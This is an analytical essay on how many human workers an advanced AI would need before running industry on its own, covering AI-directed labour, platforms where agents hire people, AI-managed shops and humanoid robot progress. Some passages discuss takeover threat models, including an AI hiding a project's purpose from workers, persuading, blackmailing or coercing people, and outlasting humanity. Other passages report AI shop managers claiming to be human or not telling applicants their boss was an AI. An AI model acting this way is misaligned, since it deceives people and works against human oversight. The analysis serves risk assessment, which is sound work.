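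Automating 99.9% of the work would leave enough for only 30,000 people, or one or two per site, and most sites would be empty for much of the week. If faults couldn't wait for a travelling crew, AI would still need about 100,000 people to always have somebody on duty at every site, even though they would have very little to do. The number of sites therefore sets a minimum number of people. An AI could lower that minimum by closing small sites, keeping more spare machines or flying crews between sites.

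Automation might not reduce the number of workers needed. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then scale up production. If the AI industry automated 99% of its work and grew a hundredfold, it would still need 30 million people.

The remaining people would have more power if their jobs required expertise. If 300,000 people were doing jobs that anyone could learn in an hour from an AI's instructions, the AI could replace strikers with almost any adult. If each job required ten years of experience in a chip factory, a few hundred people could halt part of the chain by walking out.

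Cotra cares how many people an AI would need because the number affects how it could take over. An AI that needed a million people would need much of society to go along with it, but one that needed only hundreds or thousands might coerce them or find willing helpers. She asked Lee whether thousands might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. He thought not, because the work is so scattered. He added that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair or replace them. If that is right, a stage when AI needs only a thousand people would be short, since even unreliable robots could replace them. But the last jobs left to people may well be the ones that require the most dexterity, and having plenty of poor robots wouldn't help with those.

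### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose an AI knows how to build robots and run the whole production chain, but everyone dies while people are still doing the work. The AI has the skills Buterin's definition requires, but it passes Cotra's test only if it can build what it needs before the power fails. Most data centres would be off within a week, and a robot factory takes far longer to build, so an AI with no machines under its control would fail however clever it was. With a solar-powered data centre and a few hundred general-purpose robots, it might succeed. The smallest viable starting system therefore needs its own source of power and enough robots to make more before the first ones wear out.

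A thought experiment from an online debate about AI risk supposes that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann on a single chip, with just one solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI, and they can build more robots from scavenged parts. A critic objected that the power stations would break down within weeks. The reply was that solar panels don't need the grid, and that although home systems often shut down when the grid does, a good electrical engineer could fix that with car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

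This setup is like von Neumann's sea of spare parts, except that people have already made the parts. Having two robots matters because each can repair the other. Freitas and Zachary describe a similar scheme by Richard Laing, a machine whose two parts can each examine and rebuild the other.

Running on a single chip is a generous assumption. If the AI needed a modern server with eight GPUs, each copy would use around 10 kilowatts. A rooftop solar panel averages less than 100 watts over a day and night, so each copy would need more than a hundred panels, plus batteries. Solar farms have plenty of panels, but two robots would take a long time to connect them.

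Chips are the stricter limit. Suppose the AI can find ten million working chips, each copy needs ten of them, and a chip lasts six years in use and keeps indefinitely in storage. That is enough to run a million copies for six years or 100,000 copies for sixty. The AI isn't self-sufficient unless it gets a chip factory working before the chips run out. But if it runs fewer copies, it would have decades to try, and it could learn from every abandoned factory.

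The scavenger can start small because it inherits so much. NASA's lunar factory would have had only soil and sunlight, and its starting "seed" would have weighed 100 tons. Freitas and Zachary chose that figure partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much, and they stressed that their numbers were crude. Some equipment was close to its minimum size. Each of the two chemical plants weighed 1,250 kilograms, and the smallest workable one would have weighed about 1,000. Making today's most advanced chips would add much more weight, since one of the newest EUV machines weighs around 150 tonnes. On an abandoned Earth, two robots might be enough to start, though a single accident could destroy both.

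An AI might also keep itself running without being able to grow. Its robots would mine ore, make chips and mend power lines only fast enough to replace what wore out. Such an AI would fail Cotra's test because it couldn't keep adding copies, but it could still outlast humanity. Her definition is therefore stricter than necessary for judging whether an AI could kill everyone and survive.

Requiring growth still has a practical use. If an industry builds a fraction $b$ of its equipment each year and a fraction $d$ wears out, its stock changes at a rate of $b - d$. The two fractions would rarely be equal unless the AI chose to stop growing or ran short of something such as land. If 10% of the equipment wore out each year and the industry built only 9%, the stock would shrink by 1% a year and take about 69 years to halve, so the AI could appear to be sustaining itself for decades while it slowly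 declined.

The collapse would probably come sooner than that rate suggests, because a chip factory that has lost half its equipment can't make chips. Below some minimum size, an industry can no longer make all its own parts, however well it runs. To be viable, a starting system must exceed that size or reach it before its scavenged supplies run out, and then build equipment faster than it wears out. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and no later work seems to have established it.

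## People doing physical work under AI direction

An AI with no robots could still get physical work done through AI-directed labour, in which people follow its step-by-step instructions. Suppose a transformer fails and the worker replacing it has never installed one. She wears a camera and an earpiece. The AI watches through the camera, tells her which cables to disconnect and in what order, and stops her when she reaches for the wrong bolt. At the same time, it talks to the crane operator and reroutes the truck bringing the spare.

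Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect human labour directed by AI to be the first phase of a much larger expansion of industry. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They put it first because it requires only better thinking from AI, whereas later phases need new machines. The AI could advise each worker in real time, using video and sound that workers' phones would supply. It could also look for better ways to run whole factories, and could adjust plans for multi-site projects as work progressed.

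In many warehouses, software already tells workers through headsets which shelf to visit next. Guiding someone through replacing a transformer is harder, because an AI that can see a bolt can't feel how tight it is, and a worker who knows the right movement may not be able to make it. A novice with perfect instructions could probably connect cables slowly on her first day, but she couldn't weld a pipe well.

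### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply gains of 2x from better workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from having more manual workers, then round the result from 12 to 10. They call their note rough and say they are uncertain about the size of these gains.

American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but this is weak evidence that better workers produce more, since a labourer on $26 may simply live in an expensive city. Studies of output within firms are more useful. One study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a worker three standard deviations above the mean, about the best in 740, produces 1.6 times the mean. A similar study gives 1.9 times.

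David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, objected that assuming a normal distribution amounts to assuming the conclusion. If a few workers are many times better than average, an AI that brought everyone up to their level would achieve far more than a doubling. He granted that most studies measure kinds of performance where extreme results aren't possible. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on differences in performance, replied that studies usually find normally distributed output, even with objective measures, and that clearly skewed distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work. He agreed that the true spread could be wider than the studies suggest, because they miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

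A moderate skew in performance would make little difference. With a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, and the same mean and standard deviation, 1.6 becomes 1.8 and 1.9 becomes 2.3. An extreme skew would matter much more. Another study that Davidson and Hadshar cite measures performance in dollars and puts workers three standard deviations up at 25 times the median. Using 25 for the first factor would make the total gain 150-fold. That isn't believable for most manual work, because nobody packs boxes 25 times faster than the median worker.

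Manheim's objection suggests that the estimate may be too low, but there is a bigger reason to think it may be too high. Instructions through an earpiece can pass on what the best workers know, but not their strength, stamina or manual skill. A doubling would require most of the best workers' advantage to come from knowledge, or the AI to find methods that they don't use.

For better-run firms, Davidson and Hadshar rely on findings that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Three papers imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations for firms, but three for workers, because AI could improve a firm's planning much sooner than its machinery. But some of the gap between firms comes from better machines, and some from better workers, who are already included in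 the first factor.

The last doubling comes from office workers who take manual jobs once AI does their thinking more cheaply. If a share $s$ of all workers already do physical work and a fraction $m$ of the others switch, the physical workforce grows by a factor of

$$1 + m\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

In a country where 30% of workers do physical jobs, doubling the physical workforce would require 43% of the other workers to switch. In a country where 70% already do physical jobs, the physical workforce would grow by only 43% even if everyone else switched. People in physical jobs outnumber office workers worldwide, so a global doubling looks unachievable unless many subsistence farmers also move into industry.

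Multiplying the low figures for workers and firms, and adding no workers, gives a 2.7-fold gain. Using the high figures and doubling the workforce gives a 14-fold gain. But the new workers would also need tools and machines. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and buildings and $L$ is the amount of effective labour. Doubling both the number of workers and their skill makes $L$ four times as large, but if $K$ stays fixed, output becomes only 2.3 times as large. Better-run firms would raise that to about 7 times, compared with 12 times in the original calculation.

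A severalfold gain in productivity is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold one. It would still be enormous, but it would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Further growth would need more workers, and people take about two decades to grow up.

### Why demand for workers would rise first

If AI could design a power station in an afternoon, the number of new power stations would depend on how many people could pour concrete and lay cable. When AI makes thinking abundant, physical work becomes scarcer relative to everything else, so employers would want more manual workers.

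In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers a scenario in which AI can do all the cognitive work that people do but no other new technology arrives. Robots and automated factories would be very profitable, but hardly any would exist. Investors would rush to build them, outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first as resources shifted from consumer goods to robots, and idle factories would reopen to profit from the higher prices. Binder thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

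Binder modelled the build-out using American data on what each industry buys from the others, simplified to 71 sectors. He presents the additional factory jobs as plausible but gives no figure for them. The mechanism still makes sense, because machine tools are also scarce and people would have to build the first robots.

Higher demand for manual labour wouldn't necessarily raise wages. Binder describes workers entering factories because the pay improves, whereas Davidson and Hadshar describe office workers entering because their old jobs have lost their value, which would push manual wages down. Davidson and Hadshar add that pay might become more equal, since workers following an AI's instructions would be more interchangeable.

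Robots would eventually reverse the rise in demand for human labour, once they were numerous and dexterous enough. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted three years, it would cost about $1.14 an hour before electricity and repairs, and few people could live on a wage that competed with that.

The workers might even help to end the boom. Robotics companies already pay people to wear cameras while they do chores, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, according to *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026). Workers who wore cameras so that an AI could direct them would produce similar footage, which their employers could use to train robots.

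### Using the economy people already run

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their If Anyone Builds It website that a shortage of AI minds would be easy to fix, because a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, soon after its release. They expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" for everything physical until it has built its own.

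If this is right, an AI could begin to pursue its own aims before it is self-sufficient, as long as it keeps the human economy working until its own industry is ready. But human infrastructure needs people to run it, and an AI that seized a power station and drove away the staff would soon lose electricity. The AI would therefore need millions of people to keep going to work.

Most of the workers an advanced AI needed would only have to keep doing their ordinary jobs. A power-station engineer who helps supply electricity to hospitals and homes also helps supply the local data centre, whatever the AI inside it is doing. The AI would need to recruit people only for additional work, such as building a robot factory.

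Wages would probably be enough to get people to do most of the physical work an AI needed. An AI with money could order parts and hire contractors much as any company does, though it would need a person or firm to sign contracts and hold the bank account. If companies were already building robot factories for profit, nobody would find another one suspicious. Persuasion would matter more for things people wouldn't normally do for money, such as skipping a safety inspection.

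An AI could also divide up the work to hide its purpose. Machinists today often make metal brackets without knowing what they are for. Hiding the purpose is harder for large projects, because a factory has inspectors, suppliers and neighbours who ask questions. But even people who know what they are building can be wrong about who will control it.

Coercion looks much harder to use on a large scale. Blackmail might persuade one technician to leave a door unlocked, but forcing thousands of people to work requires guards, and the guards would also be people until robots could replace them. A skilled worker can also do a job badly in ways a camera doesn't show. All these methods become easier as an AI needs fewer people and less skill from them, which is one reason Cotra wants forecasts of both.

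### A marketplace for errands

AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people online. The best-known marketplace for this is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026. People create profiles with their skills and location, and an agent posts a task with a price and chooses someone to do it. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page says the poster specifies what proof the worker must send, and the site holds the payment until the poster approves the work.

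The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described some of the platform's first offers. An AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another offer was for collecting a package from a post office. The article described the platform as probably a gimmick.

Many people were willing to do the work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The figure had reached 776,000 by July, when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) discussed the legal questions, and the site now claims more than 787,000. All three figures come from the company. There was much less work available. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 public listings, which had attracted 50,953 applications. The listings offered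 12,049 places, and their breakdown suggests that posters had filled only about 295. Even that count is doubtful, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no places filled.

It is also hard to tell how often an AI was doing the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software, but the site labelled 300 of the 303 as posted by humans. A person can use the software channels and an AI can operate a web browser, so neither number is a count of AI employers.

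The best later data come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), by a researcher at MIT. The paper examines 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 had a human label, 72 had an agent or bot label and 31 had the label "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Nobody outside the platform can verify the labels, but Liteplo has also told a reporter that humans post most listings. Only 48.5% of the tasks required any physical action, and posters had already cancelled more than half of the listings.

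The same listings show a drawback of employing people from a distance, since the employer can't see whether they have done the work. About 37% asked for a photo, 27% for a video and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. YeckehZaare studied only what the listings asked for, so the numbers don't show how many people did the tasks or got paid.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article published in October, describes two completed jobs. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," though the artist Peter Weiler had placed the offer to try out the platform. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason. The Porto job is a small example of a person doing physical work without knowing its purpose, though it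 isn't clear whether a human or an AI requested it.

These are errands that almost anyone can do alone. Even if AI agents had posted every listing, that would be little evidence of whether they could organise a repair crew. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, has a *RentAHuman* page where Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, which is four cents per user a month.

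### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put AI agents in charge of small businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a vending business in Anthropic's office. An AI called Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, while people refilled the shelves. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, gave steep discounts to staff who talked it into them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

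In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Andon Labs says, in a post quoted by blooloop, that hiring people was Luna's own decision. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose two employees. Humans signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Nobody was scheduled to work on opening day, so Luna had to find an employee who could come in at the last minute. Luna also failed to tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI.

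After four months, the shop had three employees and had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites a *New York Times* report. Luna, the AI manager, had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It also posted one employee's salary in a channel other staff could read. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. She thought an AI boss wouldn't work without other humans around.

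Luna's first dismissal of an employee, in August, also depended on people. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so a worker who ignored Luna would still answer to a human company.

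A second experiment, in Stockholm, had similar results. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, manages a café where human baristas make the coffee. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Fortune (2026) reported that the café's lead agent found a barista by advertising the job, screening applicants, interviewing them by phone and making an offer, with no human involved in those steps.

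Reporters have confirmed that the businesses exist and have interviewed people who work there. Most of the evidence about which decisions the AI made comes from Andon Labs, which reads the agents' messages and benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. When sceptical readers asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, Andon Market replied with *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

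These experiments are better evidence that AI can recruit people than that it can make them more productive. Luna and Mona draw up schedules and order stock, but they don't watch their employees work and guide each movement, which is what Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI doing. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar shop under a human manager. A direct test would be to give novices a demanding repair job, have an AI guide half of them through an earpiece, and compare how many in each group finish and how long they take.

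## Robots in place of human hands and know-how

A person who replaces a transformer on an AI's instructions supplies a body and the skill to control it. A robot would need both, and people who follow robotics disagree about which is harder to get. If control is the main problem, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly, because a company can copy new software onto every robot it has sold. If the body is the main problem, it takes years to develop better hands, motors and batteries and then build factories to make them, even with excellent engineers.

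### Bodies or control?

Companies already build humanoid robots by the tens of thousands, but Cotra suspects that these do little useful work mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. She thinks self-driving cars had the same problem.

Binder supports this view with examples of remotely controlled machines. Workers have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Operators have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated with robotic arms. He also points to split-hook prostheses, which have no sense of touch and only two rigid fingers, worked by a cable. Amputees use them to farm and weld, and Binder thinks today's robot hands are already better.

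If a person can do a job through a crude gripper, the gripper is good enough for that job, and a robot that fails with the same gripper needs better control. But the person's success is only weak evidence that the job can be done quickly or cheaply that way. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so its users had reason to put up with slow, expensive work. Someone with a split hook also has a human shoulder, usually has a second hand, and can feel the pull of the cable, all of which a robot arm with a hook lacks.

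In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. His main reason is that human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She normally takes seven seconds, but with her fingertips numbed she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

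She still lights the match with numb fingers, even though she has spent her life learning to do it with touch. If a robot took 28 seconds to do the same job, four robots could match one worker, and that might be cheap enough. Touch matters more when the hand is out of sight, as when a technician feels for a connector behind a panel and can't use sight to make up for numb fingers.

A reader told Brooks about a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. He replied that many people without arms live great lives but can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work, and that companies making humanoid robots claim no restructuring will be needed. His reply is effective against those companies but much weaker against Binder, who expects factories to be rebuilt around machines. Brooks also expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years, many with wheels instead of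 feet and simple grippers instead of hands. He has decades of experience, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Sources disagree about how good robot hands are. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The 2026 Hindustan Times article *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands match or surpass the dexterity of human ones, but it also quotes Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, as saying that they can't match human sensitivity. Both accounts could be right if the best hands move well but feel little and wear out quickly.

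Walking is also a safety problem, because a full-size humanoid that loses its balance can swing its metal legs hard enough to injure someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, so the safety of a small robot is little evidence that a large one is safe. The danger will slow adoption wherever people and robots share a building, but it wouldn't matter in a factory with no people. On flat floors, wheels avoid much of the problem.

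Skilled operators could settle the dispute directly by remotely controlling an ordinary general-purpose robot and trying jobs from the AI production chain, such as changing a cooling pump or joining a fibre-optic cable. Any job they couldn't finish would need a better robot body. Some informal evidence of this kind already exists. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complains that when humanoid companies demonstrate manipulation in person, a human is always operating the robot. That undermines the companies' claims about their software, but it also means the robots' bodies can do at least those tasks under human control.

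### How a robot learns a movement

The software that controls a robot's movements is called a policy. At each moment, it takes in data from the cameras and joint sensors and outputs the next movement. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but now they mostly train a neural network, either on recordings of people or by trial and error.

Suppose the job is to plug in a cable. For training on recordings, a person operates the robot remotely, often by moving a second robot arm that the first one copies. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, says teams typically record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. In the simplest version, training then adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

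$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $o_t$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the movement the operator made, $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the movement the network would have made, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. A small sum means the robot closely copies the operator.

Copying has two weaknesses. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre from where the operator's would have been, the camera shows a view that isn't in the recordings, and the next movement may be worse. Errors also add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time, so it has to notice and correct its mistakes.

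A robot also can't learn from the recordings what the operator couldn't feel or do. Holson notes that operators get no force feedback at the wrist, have no sense of touch and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. He guesses that the resulting precision is 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to plug in a cable.

Trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, needs no operator. The robot tries a movement and receives a reward, perhaps 1 if the plug goes in and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the movements that led to rewards more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

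$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at moment $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A policy trained this way can be better than any human operator, but it may need a huge number of attempts. Real robots are slow and break, so most of the practice takes place in simulation.

Simulation works best where physics is easy to model. According to Hindustan Times, Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a somersault perfectly and then trips over a kerb that wasn't in the simulation. Developers can add random obstacles, or train the robot inside a "world model", an AI system that generates realistic interactive video. World models work less well in situations unlike their training data, so companies still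 need recordings from the real world. The Shanghai company AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where remote-controlled robots practise in mock rooms, including an entire convenience store.

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound matter to a listener, and image recognition had cameras and a network structure modelled on animal vision. There is no comparable way to record and replay touch. He adds that training robots to react to each moment's sensor readings may be a mistake, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

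Brooks's first criticism looks stronger than his second, because AI systems are already good at planning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robots, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Painting requires little force or touch, so it doesn't test the physical skills Brooks doubts. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded a Californian robotics laboratory, argues that once a robot can reliably perform single acts of dexterity, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex jobs. He expects that, in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

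### What robots were doing in late 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. Other counts are about 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and about 25,000, from the research firm IDC, reported in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), bringing its total for the year so far to more than 38,000.

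Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps AI running. Counterpoint Research estimated that more than 60% of the first half's shipments went to entertainment, data collection and research. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots. TechNode puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%, which seems to contradict this, but "commercial" could include robots rented out for entertainment. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops, and factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to a Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家.

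Humanoid robot prices are falling quickly. The average Unitree humanoid cost about $82,600 in 2023, and by 2025 its price in yuan had fallen 72%, according to Hindustan Times. IDC's average for the whole market fell from $37,000 to $29,600 by the first half of 2026. These averages probably make factory robots look cheaper than they are, because many robots sold are small models for shows and laboratories. Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study that puts the cost of one humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000.

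The clearest example of paid work is Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility Robotics. Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* reports that Digit does paid jobs for the logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. At 2,000 hours a year per person, that is about as many hours as 33 full-time workers work in a year.

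The robot Figure 02 spent eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it worked more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 metal parts. According to Centrum.cz, it did only this one task, in an area prepared for it, while the people nearby switched between jobs and dealt with anything unusual. No company has publicly shown that a humanoid robot on a production line pays for itself.

About a dozen robots from the Chinese company Leju move parts in a factory that makes wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, or about 80 hours each. One skilled worker could have handled the same parts in about 250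 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that would show this more clearly than shipment counts. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes it as the number of active robots multiplied by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Leju's robots handled about 60 parts an hour, so if the benchmark is the skilled worker's 240, their 1,000 hours count as 250.

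Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes phones and cars, has published the most detailed figures on how robots are improving. In March 2026 its humanoids fed nuts into a car production line for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time. Four months later the rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At one operation every 76 seconds, a robot performs about 379 in an eight-hour shift, so it would fail nearly eight times at a 98% success rate and nearly four times at 99%. Xiaomi hasn't explained how it counted attempts or how often people had to step in.

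Small differences in reliability matter a great deal at scale. Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told a conference in Boston in May 2026 that a one-in-a-million error would happen every day in a warehouse that ships a million items a day. According to the Korean newspaper Money Today, he said that a 90% success rate was meaningless for anyone wanting to deploy hundreds of robots.

Robots do much worse when something unusual happens. Xiaomi says its robots' success rate in non-standard situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63% during the factory trial, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*. The company used software to generate scenarios that the robots hadn't met in practice. The column doesn't say how many attempts the robots made or how unusual the situations were, so the 63% can't be reliably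 compared with another company's score. The situations also appear to be surprises within a known job, whereas a robot that took over from a repair crew would often face a job it had never done.

### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee thinks even a robot with excellent hands would have to last much longer than a prototype does. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a machine that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He gives the example of an elbow motor that grinds itself down within a week.

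Battery life has improved enough to weaken part of this. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes. Xiaomi later showed two humanoids sorting car panels for 8 hours and 5 minutes of working time, stopping to recharge after about three and six hours. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* notes that the company didn't say how long the stops took or whether people helped. When one robot dropped a panel, a third robot on wheels picked it up.

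Durability is harder to judge because no maker seems to publish the average number of hours its humanoids run between failures. City News Service says Leju's robots have met the required standard but doesn't say what the standard is. Brooks provides the best evidence of long life. He reports that a Sawyer, a one-armed factory robot his former company made, had run for 35,236 hours (about four years of continuous work) when its owners shut it down in late 2025. This shows that motors and joints can last, but not that a walking robot with delicate hands would, because Sawyer had no legs or humanlike fingers.

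For AI without people, the important ratio is between repair time and working time. Suppose a robot works for $M$ hours between failures and each repair takes $r$ hours of another robot's work. The share of all robot labour that goes on repairs is then roughly

$$f = \frac{r}{M}$$

If a repair takes 10 hours and failures come every 1,000 hours, robots spend 1% of their time repairing each other. If failures come every 20 hours, they spend half their time on repairs, and if failures come every 10 hours, they have no time for anything else. Making replacement parts takes additional time. This problem is easy to miss today because humans do the repairs and nobody counts their hours against the robots' output.

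Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling of robot production if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said it was much harder to predict when robots would become reliable. As an example, he said that ten years earlier the robotaxi company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long reaching 99.99% would take.

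### The last few percent of a job

Lee expects companies to automate only 95 to 99% of a job because they rarely need a robot that can do all of it. A simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it boxes of parts and repairs it when it jams. People and robots are then complements, so buying more robots can mean hiring more people.

Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on people. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three separate crews: one answers passengers' calls, another sends instructions when a car can't handle a situation, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers left open. The need for people can be tiny on an ordinary day but rise suddenly when something goes wrong. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars kept requesting human confirmation at dark traffic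 lights. There weren't enough people to respond, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

Waymo responded by changing the software so that its cars could be more decisive in a power cut. A taxi with motorised doors wouldn't need anyone to close them. Both are examples of how a leftover task can disappear without a robot that imitates the person who used to do it. Whether a company bothers depends on how widely it can use the solution. Automating a task pays if

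$$\frac{F}{n} + c < w$$

where $F$ is the cost of developing the solution, $n$ is the number of workplaces that can use it, $c$ is the cost of equipping each one, and $w$ is what each saves on wages. Suppose development costs $5 million, equipment costs $100,000 per workplace, and the saving is $300,000. With ten workplaces the cost is $600,000 each, so the companies keep their workers. With a thousand it is $105,000, and they don't.

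The last few percent of jobs tends to consist of tasks with few instances each, such as clearing one particular jam in one kind of machine. A general-purpose robot could do thousands of these tasks with the same body and most of the same software. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised programs, and then language models learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions at around the same time.

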